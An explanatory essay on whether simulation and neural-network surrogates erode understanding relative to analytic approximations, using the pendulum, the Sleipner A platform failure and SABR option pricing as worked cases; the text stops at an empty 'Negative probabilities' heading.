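# Does Replacing Analytic Approximations with Brute-Force Computation Erode Scientific Understanding?

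## What analytic approximations are and what has taken their place

An analytic approximation is a formula that leaves out small effects so that a person can evaluate it and reason about it by hand. Scientists and engineers relied on such formulas while long calculations were slow and expensive. After the Second World War they began to run step-by-step calculations on computers instead, first in meteorology and nuclear physics, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computer Simulations in Science* (2013), and then in most other fields. In the past decade many of them have also trained neural networks on measurements or on the output of the older programs. The newer methods are usually more accurate but harder for a person to follow.

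The worry is that scientists have gained accuracy but lost understanding. This raises three questions, which may have different answers: whether the readable approximations have really gone or are still used alongside the computer, whether experts have become worse at noticing wrong results, and whether they understand less about why results come out as they do. For example, a weather service could drop a simplified equation and still catch every bad forecast by checking it against the next day's weather, and a trader could use a formula all day without knowing when its assumptions fail.

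### The period of a pendulum

A small example is enough to fix the terms. Take a weight on a light rod of length L, let it swing without friction, and ask how long one full swing takes, there and back. This time is the period, T. Newton's laws give an equation for the angle θ between the rod and the vertical:

θ″ + (g/L) sin θ = 0

Here θ″ is the angular acceleration and g is the acceleration due to gravity, about 9.81 metres per second squared. Because of the sine, no finite combination of powers, roots, logarithms and trigonometric functions gives the period. This follows from a theorem that Joseph Liouville proved in 1834, as Villarino (2012) recounts in *The AGM Simple Pendulum*. The pendulum therefore has no closed-form solution in the usual sense of an exact answer written as a finite expression in standard functions.

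For small angles, though, sin θ is very nearly θ itself, if one measures θ in radians. At 10° the two are 0.1736 and 0.1745. Put θ in place of sin θ and the equation becomes that of a weight on an ideal spring, which first-year physics students can solve:

T = 2π√(L/g)

This is the analytic approximation. For a rod one metre long, it gives a period of 2.006 seconds. A reader can also see from it that a rod four times as long has twice the period, and that on the Moon, where gravity is about a sixth as strong, the same pendulum takes about two and a half times as long. The mass of the weight does not appear in the formula. In *Don't Kill Math*, an essay defending formulas against interactive simulations, Miller (2012) wrote, "If something is not in the equation, it simply doesn't matter." This is right for the mass, which multiplies every term when Lima and Arun write down the energy of the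 swing in *An accurate formula for the period of a simple pendulum*, and so cancels.

But the width of the swing is missing from the formula too, and the width does matter. In an approximation, a missing quantity may be irrelevant or it may be something the author chose to neglect, and a reader needs the derivation to know which. Daniel Bernoulli published the first correction in the 1740s:

T ≈ 2π√(L/g) × (1 + θ₀²/16)

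where θ₀ is the largest angle the rod reaches, in radians. One can see roughly why it has this form. The sine of an angle is always a little smaller than the angle, so gravity pulls the real pendulum back less strongly than the spring equation assumes, and the real pendulum is slower. Swinging out to the left is the same as swinging out to the right, so the correction has to start with a square. At 60° it comes to a factor of about 1.069. The exact factor is about 1.073, from a table by Gatland (2007), in *Systematic approximations for the period of a finite amplitude pendulum*. A one-metre pendulum released at 60° therefore takes 2.153 seconds. The corrected formula gives 2.144 and the plain one is still at 2.006.

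An approximation's regime of validity is the range of conditions in which the neglected effects stay small. For the pendulum one can tabulate it, taking the exact values from Gatland and working out the errors from them:

| Largest angle from the vertical | Exact period ÷ small-angle period | Small-angle formula too short by | Corrected formula too short by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15° | 1.0043 | 0.43% | 0.002% |
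| 30° | 1.0174 | 1.7% | 0.03% |
| 60° | 1.0732 | 6.8% | 0.43% |
| 90° | 1.1803 | 15.3% | 2.2% |

Both formulas always underestimate the period. The exact period is an infinite series with only positive terms, so anyone who stops the series early can know, before calculating anything, that the result will be too small.

How small a pendulum's swing must be for the plain formula to work depends on how much accuracy the user needs. Lima and Arun put the limit at 7° for an error of 0.1%, which is about what a student with a stopwatch can detect. A clockmaker needs far more accuracy. Villarino repeats the example of a grandfather clock that swings 5° to each side, which most people would call small. If its owner set the rod's length by the plain formula, the clock would lose between four and eight minutes a week. The correction also gives the effect of a change in swing. If a pendulum that beats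 seconds at 3° begins to swing out to 4°, the clock loses about eleven and a half seconds a day. The accuracy needed from larger models also depends on their purpose. *Approximating Reality* (American Scientist, 2023) gives the example of a star, which astrophysicists can reasonably treat as a sphere when they follow it over billions of years, though the assumption becomes doubtful when they study sound waves crossing it.

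### Simulating it, then fitting a network

A simulation solves a model's equations numerically, by stepping through time, dividing space into a grid or sampling at random. For the pendulum, a program starts the rod at rest at 60°, computes the acceleration from the equation above, advances the motion by a thousandth of a second, and repeats. The rod reaches the vertical after about 540 steps, or a quarter of the period. As the step gets smaller, the computed period converges to 2.153 seconds.

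The same program works at 170°, where neither formula is useful. As the release point approaches the upright position, the true period grows without limit, and someone can see this by running the program a few times. Bernoulli's correction gives a factor of only 1.62 at the upright position. The programmer can also add air drag with one more term, which is useful because Lima and Arun found that drag had visibly distorted earlier measurements above about 35°.

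One run of the program gives the period for only one length, so to learn how length affects the period, a person has to change the length and run it again. A dozen runs might suggest that the period is proportional to the square root of the length, but they would not prove it. Still, the programmer has lost less than this suggests, because the equation is in the code, and anyone who reads it can see that the mass is absent. Parwani (2004) also notes in *An Approximate Expression for the Large Angle Period of a Simple Pendulum* that the units alone require the period to be 2π√(L/g) times some function of the amplitude. The square-root rule therefore holds at every angle, and one can establish this without solving the equation.

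The line between a formula and a numerical method is also less sharp than the terms suggest. A pocket calculator computes most sines with a series or some other numerical method, as the physics blog 4gravitons points out in *What Does It Mean to Know the Answer*. According to the post, a sine counts as an exact answer because people know so much else about it, such as its derivative, its limits and its relations to other functions. The exact pendulum period is given by an elliptic integral. Mathematicians have studied these integrals closely, and someone familiar with them might well call the period a closed-form solution.

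A learned model is a function, usually a neural network, that someone fits to data or simulation output instead of deriving it. For the pendulum, one would simulate, say, ten thousand pendulums of different lengths and release angles, then adjust the network's weights until its outputs match the simulated periods. Within the range of those examples, the network can be as accurate as anyone needs, and it gives a result immediately. The gain in speed is trivial for one pendulum, but for a simulation that takes hours, it is the reason to use a learned model. The user no longer has an equation to read, though. If mass was among the inputs, the network's output will hardly vary with it, but the user can discover this only by trying different masses.

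Neural networks can go wrong outside the range of their training data. In *How Neural Networks Extrapolate*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020) studied networks built from the common ReLU unit, which outputs zero for negative inputs and passes positive ones through unchanged. They proved, for a simplified two-layer case, that such a network's predictions approach straight lines beyond the data. In experiments on networks of many sizes, a straight line fitted the predictions almost perfectly. The networks failed to extrapolate several functions, including the square root. A pendulum's period grows as the square root of its length, so a network trained on rods of up to two metres should go wrong on one of eight metres. If it continued along the slope it had reached at two metres, the period it predicted would be 25% too long.

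Martius and Lampert (2016), in *Extrapolation and learning equations*, ran a similar test. They trained an ordinary network on 1,000 slightly noisy examples of the pendulum's equation of motion, rather than its period. For outputs that never exceed 1 in size, the typical error was 0.014 inside the training range, 0.15 in a band just outside it, and 0.36 when they tested out to twice the range. A second network, built from units that compute sines and products, had an error of 0.016 out to twice the range. The first network's failure therefore comes from its general-purpose units, and a designer who already suspects the right form of the equation can avoid it.

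The small-angle formula also fails outside its range, with an error of 15% at 90°. But someone who has seen the derivation knows which assumption to check, and the correction gives a first estimate of the error. For a network, the corresponding information is in its training examples, which its users may never have seen.

### Opacity and understanding

A computation is opaque when a person cannot follow or survey its relevant steps. The philosopher Paul Humphreys introduced the idea, calling a process opaque to someone who does not know all of its "epistemically relevant elements". Beisbart (2021), in *Opacity thought through*, objects that it is unclear what these elements are. If they are large chunks of a simulation, a scientist may know them all, but if they are single additions, most hardly seem relevant. Other philosophers have proposed a plainer test, that a computation is opaque if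 nobody can check its correctness by hand.

The pendulum exposes a flaw in the hand-checking test. A network with two inputs and twenty hidden units has 81 adjustable numbers. A patient person could check its arithmetic in an afternoon, sooner than all 540 steps of the simulation, and still have no idea why the period lengthens at wide angles. Under the test, the network counts as more transparent than the simulation, which can't be right. Beisbart's own proposal works better. It defines a method as opaque to the degree that people find it difficult to know and understand why its outcomes arise. A long simulation is opaque mainly because it has so many steps, though each one is readable. A network is also opaque because its weights do not stand for anything a physicist would recognise. *From Analytical to Numerical to Universal Solutions* (Rosenthal, 2017) placed the three methods on a spectrum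 along these lines, and observed that the older numerical methods at least required people to model a system before computing it.

As a working definition, understanding is the ability to say, without running the full computation, how and why a result changes when conditions change. Someone understands a pendulum's period if they can say that it is longer on the Moon because gravity is weaker there, and longer at wide swings because the restoring pull is weaker than a spring's would be. This definition is close to a criterion from the philosopher Henk de Regt. According to a review of his book *Understanding Scientific Understanding* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, he holds that scientists find a theory intelligible if they can recognise its characteristic consequences without exact calculation. Philosophers dispute this account and all its rivals. The definition doesn't require formulas,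 because that would settle the report's question in advance, and someone who had spent a month playing with a simulation of the pendulum might also meet it.

### What was there before, in four fields

Option pricing is the example most like the pendulum. An option is the right to buy or sell something later at a price fixed now. Traders had a one-line formula for its value, Black–Scholes. Banks now also simulate models that drop the formula's assumptions, and some fit neural networks to the results.

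In meteorology, the analytic approximations were simplified equations that leave out sound waves and other fast motions and keep the large, slow weather systems. A person could reason with these equations, but they gave no formula for tomorrow's weather, and turning them into a forecast still took a great deal of arithmetic. Simulations of fuller equations replaced them, and learned models now compete with the simulations.

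Protein folding had less analytic theory to displace. A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape, and no theory let anyone calculate the shape from the chain by hand. Biologists had a largely qualitative account of why chains fold and what holds them together. AlphaFold, a neural network from Google DeepMind, predicts the shape.

Quantum chemistry differs from these cases because computers did its calculations all along. Chemists calculate a molecule's energy from the density of its electrons, and one ingredient, the exchange-correlation functional, has no known usable exact form. Some theorists derived approximations to it from physical principles, while others fitted theirs to data, using more and more adjustable parameters and, recently, neural networks. The readable formula at stake is one part of a large simulation.

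## How a wrong number is caught, with a formula and without one

Anyone who gets a number from a computer can test it in two ways. In a formula check, they compare it with a formula's units, signs, limiting cases or rough size. In an outcome check, they compare it with measurements, blind tests or an independent computation, without needing to know why the number came out as it did. The 1991 sinking of a Norwegian gas platform illustrates both. A simulation had put one force in the structure at about half its true value, and an engineer could have worked out the right value on paper in a few minutes.

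### The sinking of Sleipner A

Statoil, then Norway's state oil company, ordered the Sleipner A platform for a gas field in the North Sea. The builder, Norwegian Contractors, had already delivered eleven concrete bases of the same type. Each was a cluster of hollow cells that floated during construction and later stood on the seabed. Sleipner A had 24 cells, four of which extended upwards as shafts to support the deck. Neighbouring cells enclosed small triangular gaps called tricells. These were open at the top, so they filled with seawater once the cells went under, and the water pressed on walls that in places had only air behind them.

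On 23 August 1991 a crew was lowering the base in a fjord near Stavanger to prepare it for its deck. When the base was about 5 metres short of the planned depth, one tricell wall gave way under a head of about 65 metres of water, according to *Failure of an Offshore Platform* (Collins, Vecchio and colleagues, 2000). Two of them had investigated the failure for the firm responsible for the design. Water entered a shaft at almost 1,000 tonnes a minute, faster than the pumps could remove it, according to *The Sleipner sinking and Draugen* (2018), a page from the Norwegian industrial heritage site Draugen Industriminne. The base broke up as it sank and reached the bottom about 18 minutes later. All 22 people on board escaped. The structure had cost $180 million, and Collins and colleagues put the total loss at about $700 million.

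Accounts differ on how deep the water was at the gas field itself. An excerpt from a report by SINTEF, the research institute that advised Statoil's investigators, gives 82 metres, while Wackers (2004), in *Resonating Cultures*, a study of the design process, gives 89. The other reported depths fit 82 better. *Statoil Cites Design Errors in Sleipner Structure Loss* (Oil & Gas Journal, 1991) reports that Statoil placed the first break 32 metres above the bottom of the structure. The bottom was therefore 97 metres down, 5 metres short of the depth planned for receiving the deck. A base of this type sits about 20 metres deeper at that stage than it does in service, which gives a depth of about 82 metres at the field.

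The designers had calculated the forces with finite element analysis, the standard kind of simulation for structures. An engineer divides the structure into small blocks and assumes that the material inside each one deforms in some simple way. The program finds how far the corners of the blocks must move for the forces there to balance the loads, then calculates the stresses inside each block from those movements. The stresses are close to the true ones when the blocks are small and regular, but may be far off when they are large or distorted, because the program balances the forces only at the corners.

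The Sleipner model had 23,000 elements. At the wall that failed, it gave a shear force only 53% of the correct value, according to Oil & Gas Journal. Shear is the force with which one slice of the wall tends to slide past the next. SINTEF reports the equivalent 47% underestimate, while NAFEMS's *The Sleipner Incident* (2016), a worked exercise from an association of simulation engineers, gives 45% and Wackers 43%.

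Wackers traces the error to a change the designers thought clever. They had made the tricell walls thinner to save weight, found them too long for their thickness, and filled in the tricells' sharp corners to shorten them. In the computer model, this cut the number of elements along each wall from six to four. Some of these were also skewed, by 13° and 26° from a rectangle. When NAFEMS tested a similarly distorted mesh, the shear force was 48% wrong at the middle of the element, and 62% wrong if that value was used for the wall's end. According to Barry's undergraduate paper *The Loss of the Sleipner A Platform* (2013), the designers also extrapolated the shear to the wall's end along a parabola, although it varies linearly in such a wall.

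### The same force by hand

Take a horizontal strip of the wall one metre high, with a span L between the two corners that hold it, and let the water press on it with a pressure p. The total push on the strip is p × L. The strip isn't moving, so the two corners together must push back just as hard. The two ends are alike, so each supplies half:

V = pL/2

where V is the shear force at each end. The properties of the concrete do not enter, and neither does the thickness of the wall.

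The figures in the NAFEMS exercise imply a span of 5 metres and a thickness of 0.55 metres. The shape is idealised, so the result is only approximate for the real wall. Seawater weighs about 1,025 kilograms per cubic metre, so the pressure under 65 metres of it is 1,025 × 9.81 × 65, or about 654,000 newtons per square metre. Multiplying by half the span gives a shear force of 1.63 million newtons on each metre of the wall's height, roughly the weight of 167 tonnes. An analysis that found 53% of this force would have given 0.87 million newtons.

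Two other forces in the wall depend on how stiff the corners are, so balance alone doesn't determine them. A hand calculation has to assume that the corners are wholly or partly rigid. NAFEMS made this assumption and then compared its hand estimates with a fine-mesh simulation. The simulated compression along the wall was 10% higher than the hand estimate, and the simulated bending moment at its end was about an eighth lower. NAFEMS judged that an engineer could still have sized the wall safely from the hand estimates, without a finite element analysis.

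Even a coarse simulation could give the right shear force. In the NAFEMS model, the forces at the elements' corners add up to the correct shear on any mesh, and only the stresses inside the elements go wrong. NAFEMS also got the exact answer from the stresses on a coarse mesh of regular elements. It used the fact that shear rises in a straight line from zero at the middle of the wall, so the stress at the end is twice the stress a quarter of the way along.

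### Checks against a formula

Checking units is the least demanding test, since the user needs only the units of the inputs. In the pendulum formula 2π√(L/g), dividing metres by metres per second squared gives seconds squared, and the square root gives seconds. A programmer who typed g/L by mistake would get an answer in "per second" and know that something was wrong. A unit check cannot catch an error in a pure number such as 2π, which has no units. If the programmer left out the 2π, the answer would still be in seconds, but the period of a one-metre pendulum would come out as 0.32 seconds instead of 2.0.

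A wrong input can have the right units too. Werkle and Bock (1996), in *Zur Anwendung der Finite-Element-Methode in der Praxis*, describe 13 errors that checking engineers found in finite element work on buildings. One designer had entered the stiffness of the soil under a ground slab as 10,000 meganewtons per cubic metre instead of 10, and did not notice. Someone who knew the typical stiffness of soil would have seen the mistake. One case can't show how often people skip such order-of-magnitude checks, which is a question for experiments. The check needs only a rough estimate of the right value, but it misses any error smaller than the uncertainty in that estimate.

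To check a sign, the user has to know which way the result should move, and the check won't catch an error in size alone. Suppose a programmer wrote Bernoulli's correction to the pendulum's period with the wrong sign, as 1 − θ₀²/16. The units would be right, and the period would be almost right for narrow swings. At 60°, though, the program would give a shorter period than the uncorrected formula, and anyone who knows that wide swings take longer would reject it. One designer in Werkle and Bock's collection had modelled the walls standing on a ground slab as rigid supports, so the program treated the slab like a ceiling resting on them. The bending moments came out entirely wrong, negative beneath the walls and positive between them. An engineer who pictures the soil pushing up on the slab would expect the opposite. In the NAFEMS study, some coarse meshes gave a shear force with the wrong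 sign on one side of the critical section.

A limiting case is a condition so extreme or so simple that the answer is already known. As a pendulum's swing shrinks, its period must approach 2π√(L/g), and a program that approaches anything else is wrong. For the tricell wall, if the corners were perfectly rigid, the bending moment at the wall's end would be pL²/12. Real corners give a little, so the true moment has to be smaller, and a simulation that gives a larger one has a mistake. This check misses errors that disappear in the limit. If the programmer wrote 1/8 instead of Bernoulli's 1/16, the program would be right for narrow swings but would add twice the proper correction at 60°.

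A scaling check compares two results. Quadrupling the length of a pendulum's rod must double its period, for any given starting angle. The network trained on rods of up to two metres fails this check if it extrapolates in a straight line to eight metres, because it then makes the period two and a half times as long as at two metres. Nobody has to time a real pendulum to find the error. The check cannot detect a wrong constant factor, so a program that omits the 2π still passes.

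Each of these checks is limited by the accuracy of its formula. Suppose a faulty simulation gives 2.05 seconds for the period of a one-metre pendulum released at 60°. The right answer is 2.153, so the simulation is almost 5% out. But the plain formula gives 2.006, which is nearly 7% out, so a user who compares the two will find them close and may be reassured. Bernoulli's correction gives 2.144, which is accurate enough to expose the error. The shear formula for the wall is exact once the pressure and span are known, so an engineer could have used it to find a 5% error as well as the 47% one.

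### Checks against another result

Engineers usually test a simulation first by refining the grid, which means repeating the calculation with smaller elements or shorter time steps. If the answer changes, the first grid was too coarse. When NAFEMS tried this on a simplified model of the wall, it needed 32 elements along each edge to bring the forces calculated from stresses to within 5% of the correct values. Even then, the moment read from the elements on one side of the section was 20% off. On the coarsest grids, halving the element size made one error larger. Refinement also tests only whether the program solves its own equations correctly. If the load or the soil stiffness is wrong, the answer will converge on a wrong value.

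Another test is whether the result obeys a conservation law. A pendulum without friction must keep its energy. If a program uses the simplest method, computing each new position and speed from the old ones alone, a one-metre pendulum swinging through a small angle gains energy at every step. With steps of a thousandth of a second, it has 2.7 times its original energy after 100 seconds. A programmer can automate this check, but it misses errors that keep the conserved quantity constant. If someone enters a rod length of two metres instead of one, the energy stays constant and the period is 41% too long. The hand calculation for the wall is also a check of this type because it uses only the balance of forces, so formula checks and outcome checks overlap here.

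An independent code is a second program written by someone else, preferably using a different method. After the sinking, SINTEF recalculated the tricell forces with other software and got much higher values. Werkle and Bock describe a beam program whose new version miscalculated a load that the old version had handled correctly. Running both would have exposed the fault. The two calculations have to be independent. Norwegian Contractors told Shell that the base of its Draugen platform, then under construction, contained the same error, so agreement between the two designs would not have shown that either was right. Shell stopped work for about three months while analysts inside and outside the company repeated the calculations. Two codes will also give the same wrong answer if both start from the same wrong drawing.

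Held-out data are examples that the builder of a neural network sets aside before training. With ten thousand simulated pendulums, one might train the network on nine thousand and test it on the rest. A network that had only memorised its examples would fail the test. But if all the simulations, including the held-out ones, left out air drag, the network would pass and still be wrong about real pendulums. The test also covers only the range the examples came from.

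In a blind prediction, the predictor commits to an answer before learning the result, and so cannot adjust the model until it fits. In the Toronto team's first computer run, the tricell failed at a head of 62 metres, close to the 65 at which the real wall had broken. But the team ran the program after the platform had sunk, so the result is weaker evidence than a forecast would have been. Even success in a blind test on one set of problems may not carry over to problems of a different kind.

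Methods that give probabilities can be checked for statistical calibration. Of all the days to which a forecaster assigns a 30% chance of rain, about 30% should have rain. Meteorologists use this check along with other scores. It can reveal overconfidence across many cases, but not a mistake in any one of them, and it is of little use for rare events. Before Sleipner A, Norwegian Contractors had delivered eleven bases of this type and lost none. Even if each had had a 24% risk of sinking, there would have been a one in twenty chance that all eleven survived.

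### Before there are any measurements

Held-out data, blind prediction and calibration all depend on known results, so they say little about conditions that nobody has met. The other checks work anywhere, as long as the formula's regime of validity extends to the new conditions. Here is how each would have fared with the Sleipner error:

| Check | Needs measurements or known results? | Would it have exposed the Sleipner error? |
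|---|---|---|
| Units | No | No, a force half the proper size is still in newtons |
| Sign | No | No, the force pointed the right way |
| Limiting case | No | No, at zero depth the right and wrong forces are both zero |
| Scaling with depth | No | No, 53% of the force at 30 metres is 53% at 60 |
| Order of magnitude | No | Only with an estimate good to better than a factor of two |
| Force balance | No | Yes |
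| Finer grid | No | Probably, in a separate model of one tricell |
| Independent code | No | Yes, as it did afterwards |
| Held-out data | Yes | Not applicable, since nobody had fitted the model to data |
| Blind prediction | Yes | Yes, if someone had tested a full-size section of wall |
| Calibration | Yes | No, eleven successes were too few |

Fewer of these checks work for a learned model. It has no grid to refine, and a second network trained on the same examples will have the same gaps. In new conditions, its user can still check it against formulas, against conservation laws if it outputs the quantities they involve, and against the simulation it replaced if anyone still runs it.

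Engineers can also test the structure physically. The original wall got its first full test when the base was lowered into the fjord. After the base sank, Norwegian Contractors had full-size sections of the wall tested, and the results confirmed the cause. Wackers reports that the builders of the replacement base ran full-scale tests before each new stage of loading.

### Whether the designers should have found the error

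The hand check was available, since the engineers who built the replacement relied on it. Lost gas income was perhaps $1 million a day and repairing the software would take a long time, so they designed the new base with the slide-rule methods of twenty years earlier. Most of the base had been built before the new computer results arrived, according to Collins and colleagues.

It is less clear that anyone expected a force balance on this particular wall. Statoil concluded that the internal controls of Norwegian Contractors and a subcontractor should have revealed the errors, and that the engineers had made few independent evaluations of the computer's results. But none of these accounts mentions a rule that required a force balance on each wall. The engineers did make manual checks, but the software's own results determined what they checked. The software examined several thousand locations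 under several hundred loads and picked out the critical ones for them to check by hand. Because it had calculated the shear too low and the strength too high, it did not select the ends of the tricell walls.

NAFEMS writes only that the designers apparently made no such calculation, which would have compared the force with the load. They did examine the mesh. In October 1988 the engineering firm Olav Olsen raised concerns about the skewed elements, and an outside reviewer worried about long, narrow ones. The design team corrected some elements but kept those in the tricells. A handbook accepted skews of up to 45°, and similar elements had passed review on an earlier platform.

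Wackers argues from this history that there was no error at the time, and that investigators constructed one afterwards because they knew the outcome. This is fairly persuasive for the mesh, since each choice was defensible by the standards of the trade. It is less persuasive for the shear force, because the formula is elementary and the engineer could have applied it without hindsight, given a reason to check that wall among thousands of places. Norwegian Contractors had such a reason, having found cracks in the tricell corners of an earlier platform, Statfjord A, in the 1970s, though later designs seemed to have solved the problem.

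A correct shear force might still not have saved the platform, because the steel reinforcement was a second cause of the failure. Stirrups, the steel loops that run through a wall's thickness and resist shear, stopped just below the point of failure. The bars across the tricell corner, anchored by steel plates at their ends, were too short at about a metre long. Collins and colleagues calculated that the wall would have held about 20 metres more water if the stirrups had continued upwards or if the bars had been half a metre longer. That would have been enough for the planned 70 metres, but not for the 105 metres that a safety factor of 1.5 required.

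The designers had judged the wall's strength with a formula from the Norwegian concrete code that overestimated how much compression along the wall strengthened it. The formula predicted failure at a head of 120 metres, almost twice the true figure. If that prediction rests on the correct shear force, an engineer could have found the simulation's mistake by hand, put the right force into the formula, and still passed the wall, because 120 metres is above the 105 needed to pass. Statoil's investigators similarly found that the design would have been wrong even with the right forces, because the joint needed its own detailed analysis.

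## Option pricing: from Black-Scholes to simulation and neural networks

A call option is the right to buy something on a set date at a set price, the strike. A put option is the right to sell on the same terms. If the strike is 100 and the share stands at 120 on that date, the holder of a call gains 20. If the share stands at 90, the holder lets the option lapse and gains nothing. It is harder to say what the option is worth beforehand. After the Sleipner sinking, engineers could load a full-size piece of wall and see when it broke, but nobody can measure an option's value this way, because the final day shows only what one option paid. Traders can compare their estimates with market quotes where these exist. Otherwise they depend on formulas, simulations and arguments about consistency.

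### The Black-Scholes formula

The economists Fischer Black and Myron Scholes published their option-pricing formula in 1973. A one-day example shows the main idea. A share costs 100 today and will cost either 101 or 99 tomorrow. A bank sells a call with a strike of 100 and buys half a share. If the price rises, the half share is worth 50.50 and the bank owes 1 on the option. If the price falls, the half share is worth 49.50 and the bank owes nothing. The bank ends up with 49.50 either way, so its position must be worth 49.50 today, ignoring a day's interest. The half share cost 50, so the option is worth 0.50. At any other price, somebody could make a profit without risk, which traders call arbitrage.

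The calculation never used the probability of a rise. Black and Scholes applied the same reasoning continuously, to a price whose volatility (the typical size of its percentage moves over a year) never changes. For a call that the buyer pays for at expiry, the result is:

C = F × N(d₁) − K × N(d₂)

d₁ = [ln(F/K) + σ²T/2] / (σ√T), and d₂ = d₁ − σ√T

Here F is the forward price, at which people will agree today to trade on the expiry date. K is the strike, σ the volatility and T the time to expiry in years. N(x) is the probability that a standard normal (bell-curve) variable falls below x. The share's expected growth doesn't appear because the hedge cancels it, so it makes no difference to the price, just as mass makes no difference in the pendulum formula. The model also leaves out changes in volatility, but it does so by neglecting them, as the plain pendulum formula neglects the width of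 the swing.

Traders carry a shorter version in their heads. Suppose the strike equals the forward price, which they call "at the money". Then ln(F/K) is zero, d₁ is σ√T/2, d₂ is −σ√T/2, and the formula becomes

C = F × [N(σ√T/2) − N(−σ√T/2)]

The bracket is the area under the bell curve in a strip of width σ√T around its centre. The curve's height there is 1/√(2π), or 0.399, and the area of a narrow strip is nearly its height times its width. So

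C ≈ 0.4 × F × σ × √T

With a forward price of 100, a volatility of 20% and one year to run, the rule gives 8.00 and the full formula 7.97. The rule is always slightly too high because the bell curve is lower on both sides of its centre. The error is 0.4% here and 4.5% at a volatility of 100%. Under the rule, an option with four times as long to run costs twice as much. If a pricing system returned 16 for this option, a trader would see at once that someone had probably doubled the volatility or entered four years instead of one.

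Volatility is the only input that traders cannot look up, so they use the formula to infer it from the option's market price. If the same option costs 10 in the market, the rule gives an implied volatility of 10 ÷ (0.4 × 100), or 25%. If the assumptions of Black and Scholes held, all options on one share with the same expiry date would have the same implied volatility. In practice it varies with the strike, often in a curve that traders call the smile. Constant volatility cannot account for this, as Brini, Hsieh and colleagues (2025) note in *Empirical Models of the Time Evolution of SPX Option Prices*. The formula therefore describes markets incorrectly, but traders still use it to convert between prices and volatilities.

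### Why richer models need simulation

To reproduce the smile, modellers let prices jump or let volatility vary at random. Some of these models still have fast, nearly exact solutions. For the others, people use Monte Carlo simulation. A program draws a random path for the price, records what the option would pay, repeats this many times and averages the results. The method works for almost any model, but it converges slowly. In the example above, the payoff has a standard deviation of about 13 across paths. Ten thousand paths therefore give the price to within about 0.13 and a million to within about 0.013, so ten times the accuracy takes a hundred times as many paths.

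SABR, short for "stochastic alpha beta rho", is a model of this type. Patrick Hagan and three colleagues published it in 2002, and banks use it above all for options on interest rates. Two equations define it:

dF = σ F^β dW

dσ = ν σ dZ

In each short interval, the forward price F changes by σF^β dW and the volatility σ changes by νσ dZ, where dW and dZ are random moves with correlation ρ. The volatility starts at α. Jeon, Park and Huh (2021), in *Extensive networks would eliminate the demand for pricing formulas*, explain that raising α lifts the whole volatility smile, ν changes its curvature, and β and ρ both change its slope.

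Nobody has found an exact, practical formula for SABR option prices. Choi and Wu (2019) point out in *The equivalent constant-elasticity-of-variance (CEV) volatility...*, a paper on approximations to SABR, that simulation is too slow for a trading desk, which has to reprice thousands of options many times a day. Fitting the model to market quotes adds to the work, because a program has to reprice every quoted option for each trial set of parameters. The model became popular because Hagan and colleagues supplied an analytic approximation with it.

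### Hagan's formula, worked by hand

Hagan's formula gives an implied volatility, which the trader then puts into Black's version of the Black-Scholes formula above. The derivation starts from the limit of a very short time to expiry and a strike near the forward price, then adds the first correction for time. At the money, the result is:

σ_implied = α F^(β−1) × [1 + T × (A + B + C)]

- A = (1−β)²α² / (24 F^(2−2β))
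- B = ρβνα / (4 F^(1−β))
- C = (2−3ρ²)ν² / 24

*A Geometry-Aware Residual Correction of Hagan's SABR Implied Volatility Formula* (Reghai, Tarsissi and colleagues, 2026) includes a test case with a forward price of 1, a one-year option, and α = 0.15, β = 0.5, ρ = −0.25 and ν = 0.5. The three correction terms in Hagan's formula come to 0.0002, −0.0023 and 0.0189. Their sum is 0.0168, so the implied volatility is 0.15 × 1.0168, or 0.1525. A simulation with 100,000 paths gave 0.1532. The hand calculation also shows that almost all of the 1.7% correction comes from the randomness of the volatility, and that the correction would double if the option ran for two years.

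Away from the forward price the formula needs two more pieces:

z = (ν/α) × (FK)^((1−β)/2) × ln(F/K)

x(z) = ln{[√(1 − 2ρz + z²) + z − ρ] / (1 − ρ)}

The implied volatility is then roughly the product of α/(FK)^((1−β)/2), z/x(z) and the bracket with the time correction. At a strike of 1.3, these factors are 0.1404 (including a tiny further correction), 1.023 and 1.017, which gives 0.146, compared with 0.163 in the simulation. The formula's price is 0.0024 per unit of the forward price and the simulation's is 0.0042, a much larger relative gap.

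The derivation suggests that the error should grow with distance from the forward price, because the terms that Hagan and colleagues dropped grow with time and with the distance between strike and forward. An option with a distant strike also pays mostly on paths where the volatility has first risen a good deal, and an expansion about small changes describes these paths worst. Choi and Wu report that the formula tends to become less accurate as α√T and ν√T grow. The error stayed below 2% of the starting volatility in a test where neither exceeded one, but the formula badly overestimated the volatility in a test where α√T was 3.26.

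### Which of the two numbers is wrong

In the published case, though, α√T is 0.15 and ν√T is 0.5. The gap at a strike of 1.3 is 11% of the starting volatility, far more than expected from Choi and Wu's moderate test. Reghai and colleagues take the simulation as correct and attribute the gap to the formula, but a check like the one described for Sleipner suggests that the simulation is wrong.

| Strike | Hagan's formula, ρ = −0.25 | Simulation, ρ = −0.25 | Hagan's formula, ρ = 0 |
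|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0.2077 | 0.1972 | 0.1931 |
| 0.9 | 0.1657 | 0.1588 | 0.1602 |
| 1.0 | 0.1525 | 0.1532 | 0.1532 |
| 1.1 | 0.1454 | 0.1533 | 0.1521 |
| 1.3 | 0.1460 | 0.1630 | 0.1605 |

A negative ρ means that volatility tends to fall when the price rises. This makes options with high strikes cheaper and those with low strikes more expensive, so it should tilt the smile downwards. The last column shows the formula's smile with zero correlation, which already slopes down a little because β is below 1. The simulated smile should be steeper than that, but between strikes of 0.9 and 1.1 it is flatter, and much closer to the smile for zero correlation than to the one for −0.25. The program may have applied the correlation wrongly, although zero correlation doesn't reproduce the simulated values at the highest strikes either.

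In the published case, the simulated price at a strike of 1.3 is 76% above the formula's. Random noise cannot explain this gap, which is about 36 times the simulation's standard error. The size of the time steps cannot explain it either, since it shifted the volatility by about 0.002 in the authors' own tests of a similar one-year case. They also write that the formula is well controlled when ν²T is below about 0.3, and here it is 0.25. In *PIRanNN*, Bansal, Iyer and Jain (2026) compared the formula with a simulation of eight million paths, using β = 1, ν = 0.4, maturities up to two years and strikes from 0.7 to 1.3. The formula's prices were typically 0.21% off and never more than 0.43% off.

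So someone with the formula can find a probable fault in a 2026 simulation by working out which way one parameter should tilt a curve. The simulation's standard error would not reveal the fault, because it measures only random scatter. Comparing the two methods at the money would not reveal it either, because they agree there to within half a percent.

### Negative probabilities

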